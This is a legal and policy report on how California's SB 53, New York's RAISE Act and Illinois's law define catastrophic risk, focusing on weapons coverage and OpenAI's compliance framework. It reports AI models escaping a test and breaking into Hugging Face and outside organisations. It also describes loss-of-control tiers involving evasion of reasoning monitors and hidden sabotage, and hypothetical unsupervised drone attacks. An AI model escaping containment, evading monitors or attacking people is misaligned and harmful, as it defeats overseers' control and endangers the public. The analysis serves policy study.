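# Weapons covered by frontier AI developers' safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

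## The two state laws and the weapons their definition names

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable and expensive general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

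Both laws depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk". The only weapons its definition names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons poison, biological weapons infect, radiological weapons spread radioactive material, and nuclear weapons release energy from fission or fusion. Other weapons, such as explosives, munitions, missiles, armed drones and firearms, are conventional.

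A developer that writes a framework to satisfy the law could therefore stop at CBRN weapons. Developers' documents show whether they did, but it is harder to tell whether the law was the reason, because the big companies were writing such documents before any state required them. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, though not all of them reported consistently enough.

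### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 covers models according to the computing power used to train them, and its heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that has broad training data and general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach the threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot keep a model under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

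Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, and other frontier developers have lighter duties.

The computing test already leaves out most weapons software. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage has a narrow output and needs far fewer than 10^26 computing operations, so selling it does not make a company a frontier developer, no matter how lethal the drone is.

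### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website. The act defines the framework as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. It has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters, and for weapons the one that counts most is thresholds: how the developer defines and assesses the point at which a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A capability threshold for chemical weapons might be, for instance, that a model can guide someone without training through making a nerve agent. The other nine matters are:

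- national and international standards and industry best practice
- mitigations
- review before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework itself
- security for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risk from the developer's own internal use of its models

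The developer must review the framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a weapon type from its framework would normally have to explain why publicly.

Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may put all of this in a system card, the longer report that developers publish with a model.

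Such a report can mention conventional weapons even if the developer has not tested its model for them. A rule forbidding customers to design weapons with the model belongs in the report because it is a general restriction on use. The developer can leave out a test of whether the model helps people build bombs, because it must summarise only its assessments of catastrophic risk.

Some of what developers write is not public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of material they removed and why. A published framework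 or system card is therefore good evidence of what a developer chose to disclose, but somewhat weaker evidence of everything it assesses.

### Catastrophic risk, element by element

The definition is now in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, with the same wording as the bill, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size, in a single incident, through one of three kinds of conduct by the model.

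The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage or loss.

The harm must also come from one incident. If ten people consult the same model and each sets off a bomb that kills six, sixty people die but no single incident reaches the threshold. The act does not define "incident", so it is arguable whether a coordinated series of attacks on one morning would count as one.

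Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

1. providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
2. acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or its user.

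A model's help to a person counts under the definition only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). For killing and hacking, the model itself must act without meaningful human supervision, and the means it uses don't matter. On the plain wording, the definition therefore excludes an intrusion in which a criminal directs a model step by step, as long as that direction amounts to meaningful supervision.

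The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The act does not define several of its most important terms, including "expert-level", "meaningful" and the names of the four weapon types. This probably matters little for explosives. A bomb is a chemical device in the everyday sense, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, defines them by a chemical's toxic effect on living things, whereas a conventional bomb kills by blast and fragments.

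### A bomb and a drone

Suppose a person asks a frontier model how to build a conventional bomb, follows the advice and kills 60 people in a railway station. Sixty deaths in one explosion exceed the harm threshold, and the developer could well have foreseen that someone would ask. But the case falls outside the definition because the model's conduct does not qualify. Its assistance does not count, however expert, because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon. The model did not act without human involvement, since the bomber asked the questions, bought the materials and set the charge. It also did not evade anyone's control, because it did what its user wanted.

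A lawyer could still make a weak, though not hopeless, argument that the clause on crimes applies. Someone who knowingly helps a murderer can be guilty of murder too, so perhaps a model that gives the same help has done what would be murder "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But the clause also requires conduct without meaningful human oversight or intervention, and the bomber was there throughout. This reading would also make the CBRN clause almost redundant, since help with a nerve agent that killed 60 people would be murder by the same reasoning. Courts generally avoid reading a statute in a way that makes one of its clauses redundant.

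SB 53 did not require the developer in this case to set a threshold for bomb-making or to summarise any test of it. The bombing would not be reportable as a "critical safety incident" on the ground that a catastrophic risk had materialised. An employee who had warned about the model's bomb-making advice could not rely on the act's protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk, although California's general whistleblower law might help. If the bomber had packed radioactive material around the charge, the device would have been a radiological weapon, and expert-level help in making it would have fallen within the definition.

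Suppose an operator gives control of an armed drone to an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, and leaves it to run unsupervised. The agent picks out a crowd and attacks it, killing 60 people. This is autonomous targeting, in which a system selects or engages a target and no person makes that decision. The drone is a conventional weapon, so the CBRN clause does not apply. The definition can still apply, because nobody supervised the agent and a human who did the same thing would have committed murder.

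Whether it does apply depends on facts that a developer's lawyers would contest:

- **Oversight.** An operator who had chosen the area, or who watched the video feed with a way to call off the attack, may have exercised meaningful oversight. The act gives no measure of how much is enough.
- **The crime.** A human pilot who killed 60 people through an honest mistake would more likely be guilty of manslaughter than murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. Killing that is lawful in war is not murder at all, and the exclusion for lawful federal activity separately takes out a lawful strike by the US military.
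- **The model.** The agent has to run on a frontier model, and that model has to contribute materially to the deaths. If it only planned the flight path while separate software chose the target, the developer has a fair argument that it did not.
- **Foreseeability.** The risk must be foreseeable and material in the first place, which is easier to show for a model that its developer sells for controlling machinery than for one it sells as a writing assistant.

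If the agent escaped its operator's control before the attack, the clause on evading control would also apply, regardless of which crime the killing resembled. The incident reporting rules have no minimum of 50 victims. They treat any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident, so an escaped agent that injured one person with a drone could trigger a report.

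Different facts could reverse these results. If a person flies the drone while a model suggests targets, the case is probably outside the definition, much like the bomber's. An agent that buys the parts for a conventional bomb, pays an unwitting person to deliver it and sets it off, all without supervision, may be inside the definition.

### A minimum for frameworks

The definition sets a minimum for frameworks. A large developer has to address expert-level help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, and models that commit cyberattacks, violent crimes or property crimes without supervision. It does not have to address people using a model to make explosives, design a missile or modify a rifle. A framework must cover the risk of an unsupervised model killing someone with a conventional weapon if that risk is foreseeable and material, but the developer does not have to name the weapon.

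The weapons named in SB 53's definition are a minimum, and nothing in the act prevents a developer from setting a threshold for explosives, testing its models for help with munitions or publishing the results. The act encourages disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", and its duties add to those in other laws. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The act does not prohibit releasing a model that gives bomb-making advice, or even one that gives expert help with a nerve agent. It requires the developer to publish how it handles the nerve agent risk and to do what it published. A developer that goes beyond the minimum does take on some legal risk, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

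California has no scheduled review of its list of weapons. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which names the weapons. It can lead to changes in who has to write a framework, but the Legislature would have to act separately to change what the framework must cover.

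### New York and Illinois

New York reached the same definition by amendment. The legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, and on March 27, 2026, MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed S. 8828. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals and replaces the 2025 article. The new definition of catastrophic risk follows California's clause by clause, with the same threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions. The computing and revenue tests also match California's. The law covers frontier models that people develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York.

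The duties differ slightly. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's law also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. The office could use that power to ask developers for more information, but it is doubtful that it could add conventional weapons to a definition written into the statute. From January 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report recommending any updates to the law. Its recommendations are not limited to who the law covers, as those from California's review are.

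No developer has yet had to publish a framework under the RAISE Act. The act was originally due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amending bill moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) also dates the duty to publish from the start of 2027. The frameworks that developers have published so far to meet a state law were published under California's SB 53.

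Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does have the same harm threshold, the same three kinds of conduct in the same words and the same exclusions, so a bomb built on a model's advice would be outside the definition in all three states.

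The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028. From then on, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other two laws requires. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, including whether it follows its own framework. An auditor would therefore have reason to look at conventional weapons only if the developer had chosen to include them in that framework.

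### Changes since October 2026

The definition appears to have stayed the same through the autumn of 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By the September 30 deadline, Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that the Legislature sent him. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) lists their subjects, which include chatbots, health care AI, digital replicas and AI auditing but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The article covers only major bills, so it could have left out a minor technical amendment to SB 53, but probably not a new weapon category.

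New York has spent the same months preparing to enforce its law. On November 10 the state opened the portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). On November 17 the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, and guidance from the Department of Financial Services now sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal-use risk, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. None of these steps changes which weapons the law's definition names.

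New York lawmakers have also proposed a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would impose daily fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, extend coverage to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models within three years, and require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* highlights these changes, none of which concerns weapons. Unless New York enacts the bill or another amendment first, the March 2026 definition will be in force on January 1.

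## How a legal definition could narrow a framework, and how to tell

SB 53 lets developers cover explosives or missiles in their frameworks, but it penalizes them for breaking any promise they make there. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer to promise only what the definition requires. Under this hypothesis, called anchoring, the legal definition caused developers to keep their scope narrow. Under the competing hypothesis, called mirroring, lawmakers copied a scope developers already used, so the frameworks would name the same weapons if the law had never passed. Both could be partly true, since lawmakers may have copied the scope companies used in 2025 and then discouraged them from widening it by attaching penalties.

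### Why a developer might leave a weapon out

Suppose a developer's safety team wants to add a commitment to its framework. Before every major release, the company will test whether the model can help an untrained person make high explosives, and it will add safeguards if it can. Once the company published that commitment, several provisions of the act that the California Legislature passed would apply to it:

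- **Compliance.** A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty. The amount depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Skipping the explosives test before one release could be a violation.
- **Reporting.** The company would have to account for the test in each new model's transparency report, so outsiders could notice if it was missing.
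- **Statements.** The developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with," the framework. There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and "made in good faith". It protects only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be fined for not following it.
- **Changes.** The company would normally have to justify publicly any later decision to drop the commitment.

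The act also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act. That protection would probably cover an employee who warned the Attorney General that the company had skipped its explosives test, because the company would have failed to follow its own framework.

If the company leaves explosives out of the framework, none of these provisions applies to them. SB 53 does not require the company to tell anyone if it runs the same test privately, changes it or stops it. The argument for anchoring is therefore mainly about what developers publish, since a company might test for more than its framework lists.

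The mechanism has weaknesses. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer could also argue that a passage on explosives is not legally part of its framework, because the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks and help with a conventional bomb is not such a risk. No court appears to have considered this, and courts must interpret the act liberally, so a cautious lawyer would probably not rely on the argument.

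A company that worries about penalties can also keep a weapon in its framework but write about it vaguely. A promise to "consider" explosives when assessing a model is almost impossible to break. Anchoring could therefore produce vague frameworks as well as narrow ones.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If the state asks for more detail, each weapon a developer names will bring more commitments, and developers will have more reason to leave weapons out.

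### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own published commitments twice in 2026.

The first accusation came in February, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety policy. The Midas Project said the policy required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

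OpenAI replied that the wording of its policy was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

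The second accusation concerned a separate compliance framework that OpenAI published in May. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the company had promised in this framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework rather than the compliance framework, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

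An extra category could raise the maximum penalty, depending on how a court counts violations, which the act does not specify. If every missing tier were a violation, three releases with four missing tiers each would make twelve violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million. A fifth category, such as explosives, would raise the maximum to $15 million. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million however many categories the framework had.

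SB 53's definition does not include harmful manipulation, so by including it OpenAI may have taken on a risk of penalties in California that the state's law did not require. OpenAI had another reason to include it, because when it announced the document it said it was also aligning its practices with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a case for SB 53 penalties over either accusation. He investigated OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The opening of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,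 and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.

The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Neither claim directly seeks SB 53 penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could perhaps use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

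OpenAI has faced public accusations, a subpoena and a lawsuit in SB 53's first year, but apparently no penalty under SB 53 itself. The state's suit slightly weakens the argument for anchoring. If California can sue a company for misleading the public about its internal policies, moving a commitment from the compliance framework to a voluntary policy reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it.

### The case for mirroring

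The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks, and the law requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate industry best practice. Both facts support the view that the legal definition mirrors the companies' policies. Lawmakers who wanted a transparency law that companies could follow at once had good reason to ask for what the companies were already doing. If the companies' policies named only CBRN weapons, a definition based on them would too.

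The findings show that lawmakers knew developers were publishing frameworks, but not that lawmakers took the list of weapons from them. Lawmakers and developers could both have taken it from somewhere else, since governments grouped these four weapon types together long before anyone wrote an AI safety policy.

OpenAI (2025) wrote to California in August 2025, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final act includes a much narrower version. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule only for reporting critical safety incidents, so every large developer still has to publish a framework.

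The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 for a federal framework that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A company might support such a law because it already does what the law requires, or because the law would let it do no more than that. OpenAI's support is consistent with either reason.

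### Pressure to cover more

Several things could lead a developer to cover conventional weapons even though SB 53 doesn't require it.

Reputation is one reason a developer might test for more than the law requires. If someone used a model's advice to bomb a railway station, reporters would ask whether the developer had tested for that, and "the law did not require it" would be a poor answer. Incidents can also change what rules a company supports. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That request concerned cybersecurity and containment, but a serious attack with conventional weapons might lead to a similar request about weapons.

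Developers can also make wider commitments in voluntary policies. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A company with both kinds of document can keep the compliance framework close to the law and put its other commitments in the voluntary policy. This makes it easier to cover more weapons, but also to leave them out of the document that the state can enforce.

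Customers may also put pressure on developers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model does not want the product to give bomb-making instructions. But it probably cares more about whether the model refuses such requests than about which weapons the developer's framework lists, so this pressure is more likely to affect safeguards and usage policies than frameworks.

Finally, other laws apply whatever a framework contains. In November 2026, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over AI agents that acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against all six companies. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law applies regardless of the definition of catastrophic risk. People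 injured by a conventional bomb might try a similar claim if a model had helped the bomber, although it is uncertain whether they would win. A developer that considered such a case would have a reason to test for explosives even if its framework left them out.

### Four tests

The two hypotheses predict different things about developers' documents. The table gives the prediction of each in its simplest form.

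| Test | If anchoring is right | If mirroring is right |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | Developers limit their documents to CBRN weapons only after the legal definition appears | Developers' policies name only CBRN weapons before lawmakers write the definition |
| Whose wording do the documents reuse? | Frameworks adopt the statute's phrases | The statute adopts phrases from earlier company policies |
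| Did the scope change after the law? | Developers drop weapon types from documents or tests | Developers cover the same weapons as before |
| What happens where a different law lists different risks? | Developers change their list to match that law | Developers keep their own list |

A legal definition cannot have caused a company to write a narrow policy before the definition first appeared in a public draft. The draft date matters because a company can react to a bill before it passes. The definition California adopted in 2025 therefore cannot explain a CBRN-only policy written in 2023 unless a draft was already public by then. Even if the policy came first, the law could later have stopped the company from adding to it.

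Shared wording is weaker evidence that a statute narrowed a framework. A framework that repeats "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon has clearly borrowed from the statute, but lawyers often repeat a statute's words to show compliance, and the company may still test exactly what it tested before. Shared wording is more informative when it is unusual, such as an odd phrase from a company policy that later appears in a bill.

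Changes after the law would be the most direct evidence of narrowing. If a developer had a threshold for explosives in 2025 and dropped it in 2026, the justification that SB 53 requires might explain why, although the company would write it itself. The developer could also have dropped the threshold for another reason, such as better safeguards or a decision to spend its testing budget elsewhere. Comparing frameworks with system cards is important because the law affected only the document if a framework became narrower while the tests stayed the same.

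An unchanged scope is harder to interpret. A company that never planned to cover explosives would publish the same framework as one that decided against it because of the penalties. Both mirroring and the version of anchoring in which the law discourages additions predict no change.

Comparing laws avoids some of this problem, because the same company writes for both at about the same time. OpenAI's category for harmful manipulation may be an example. If OpenAI added it because the European code named it, that would be good evidence that naming a risk gets it into frameworks. It would be weaker evidence that omitting a risk from a law keeps it out, because a company might add the risks one law requires without dropping those another omits.

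### One law and a handful of companies

Even if all four tests gave the same result, they would not measure how much the law changed developers' frameworks. Measuring that would require comparing developers that SB 53 covers with similar developers that it doesn't, and hardly any similar developers are exempt. Companies below the computing and revenue thresholds have less money and usually less capable models, so they might publish narrower policies for those reasons alone. Very few companies are covered, too. The nonprofits' lawsuit names only five groups of companies, and a single unusual one could change any average.

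Comparing the same companies before and after the law doesn't solve the problem, because SB 53 started to apply to all of them on the same day and much else changed in 2026. Models became more capable, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Any of these could have led a developer to change its framework. The New York and Illinois laws won't provide a useful comparison on weapons either, because they name the same four types as California's.

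The companies also watch each other and take part in writing the rules. If one developer added explosives and others followed, the law would not be the cause, but the documents alone might not show that. The clearest evidence that SB 53 had narrowed a framework would be a draft with a section on explosives that the company's lawyers had removed because of the law. Companies normally keep such drafts confidential, so one would probably become public only through a lawsuit or an employee.

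## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks say about weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a compliance framework, which California can enforce, and an older voluntary safety policy. Anthropic announced its compliance framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its own on May 28, 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect.

OpenAI's framework names all four CBRN weapon types and no conventional weapons, but it sets capability thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's descriptions of its framework also list the four CBRN types and no conventional weapons.

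### The risks OpenAI covers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The document names two sets of rules, serving as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of a fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because it covers both, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in Europe's.

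OpenAI's definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries. It limits catastrophic risk to three kinds of conduct by the model, while OpenAI's definition has no such limit. If a bomber used a model's advice to kill 60 people in a railway station, the attack would fall outside SB 53's definition but reach OpenAI's harm threshold.

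The bombing drops out at the next step, where OpenAI lists the categories of risk that its definition "currently addresses":

- cyber offense, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- CBRN, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

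None of these categories includes help with a conventional bomb. OpenAI says it chose them based on its own research, "relevant legal and policy guidance and requirements" and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies. It doesn't explain how much the law influenced the list or whether anyone proposed a category for other weapons.

OpenAI's CBRN category covers the same four weapon types as SB 53 but more kinds of help. SB 53 covers expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon. OpenAI's category also covers help with designing, acquiring, distributing and using one, so it would include a model that helped someone find a supplier for the ingredients of a nerve agent. OpenAI may have gone beyond California's minimum because the same document had to satisfy the European code.

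### Tiers for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI sorts a model's CBRN capabilities into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Weapons in the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers little advantage over public information or search engines, or gives experts minor help | None |
| 2 | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Biological and chemical |
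| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses tools and equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Biological |

OpenAI's framework names chemical weapons only in tier 2. A "novel threat vector" in tier 3 could perhaps be a new chemical agent, but the only example given is biological, and the clause about completing the whole cycle mentions only biological threats. OpenAI says it puts biological tests first because biological threats could do more harm.

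Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that approximate these capabilities. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Some tests can help rule that out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, so OpenAI also considers evidence from consultants, outside evaluators and experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. The document doesn't say which safeguards apply to each tier.

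No tier mentions explosives, so a model's score on an explosives test could not change its tier. OpenAI could still run such a test, but the framework does not define a role for the result in release decisions.

The wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion even for biological and chemical weapons, because it doesn't quantify "meaningful" help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that the fuller frameworks companies published as compliance deadlines approached have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The seven outside experts who graded nine AI companies for the index gave OpenAI a C+ for its safety frameworks and Anthropic a B-. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days after OpenAI published its compliance framework, so OpenAI's grade may mostly reflect its voluntary policy.

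### Why OpenAI sets no nuclear or radiological tier

OpenAI says that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It argues that making a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of expertise and classified information, and that there are physical barriers such as access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It says these physical barriers, along with legal controls on information and equipment, mean that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It promises to keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and to consult national security officials and experts about how to assess them.

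This argument is reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a company without access to classified designs can't easily tell whether a model's answers about these weapons are correct, so it can't learn much from testing the model.

OpenAI's reasoning is much weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with an ordinary explosive charge, so it needs no fissile material, missile or classified design. The main obstacle is getting a strong radioactive source. OpenAI discusses nuclear and radiological threats in the same passage, but nearly all its reasons are about nuclear weapons.

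The lack of a radiological tier in OpenAI's framework also affects its coverage of conventional weapons. A dirty bomb contains an explosive charge, so OpenAI would probably have to ask a model about explosives to test whether it could help someone make one. A radiological tier would have been the most likely way for the framework to cover explosives without giving them their own category.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to naming a conventional weapon when it mentions ballistics, which it treats as a barrier that makes a nuclear attack less likely. It has no tier for whether a model makes ballistics easier, so if models became good at missile design, that barrier would weaken and the CBRN tiers would not measure the change.

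These gaps also matter legally. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names radiological and nuclear weapons, and a framework must describe how the developer approaches thresholds for that risk. OpenAI's stated approach is to continue its research, and it could argue that expert-level help with a nuclear weapon is not yet a foreseeable and material risk. No court appears to have decided whether that is enough. The mismatch is also useful evidence on whether the law narrowed what developers assess. The statute may explain why OpenAI names four weapon types, but if OpenAI had simply taken its thresholds from the statute, it would have one for each type instead of for only two.

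### Murder and assault under loss of control

SB 53 could cover autonomous targeting through its clause on crimes by unsupervised models, which applies whatever weapon the model uses. OpenAI includes the substance of that clause in its loss of control category, which covers a model evading the control of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be "a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. The statute lists the same four crimes in the same order.

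OpenAI may narrow the crimes by placing them under loss of control. Suppose an unsupervised agent with an armed drone kills exactly the people its operator wanted dead. SB 53's clause on crimes can apply, but nobody lost control of the agent in the ordinary sense. The case matches OpenAI's reference to autonomous murder but fits poorly with the rest of the category, which concerns models that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down.

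OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers measure how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people:

- In tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with several steps but falls short of human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations where someone has prompted it heavily.
- In tier 2, it does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning.
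- In tier 3, it outperforms even the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Most of OpenAI's examples come from software and computer-based work. They include completing coding projects, inserting hidden flaws that survive expert review, and acquiring resources despite active countermeasures. No tier or example involves killing or injuring anyone, controlling a vehicle, or using a weapon.

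OpenAI could defend this by saying that a test of autonomy gives early warning of many crimes at once, since a model that can't carry out a long plan can't plan and commit a murder on its own. This defense works for a model that hires an unwitting courier and buys bomb parts over several weeks. It works less well for an armed drone, because a model in tier 1 might be able to pick out a crowd and attack it within minutes, without expert ability at complex projects and without deceiving anyone.

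OpenAI also says these tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves. The part of the framework closest to autonomous targeting is therefore provisional, and its measurements provide little information about violence.

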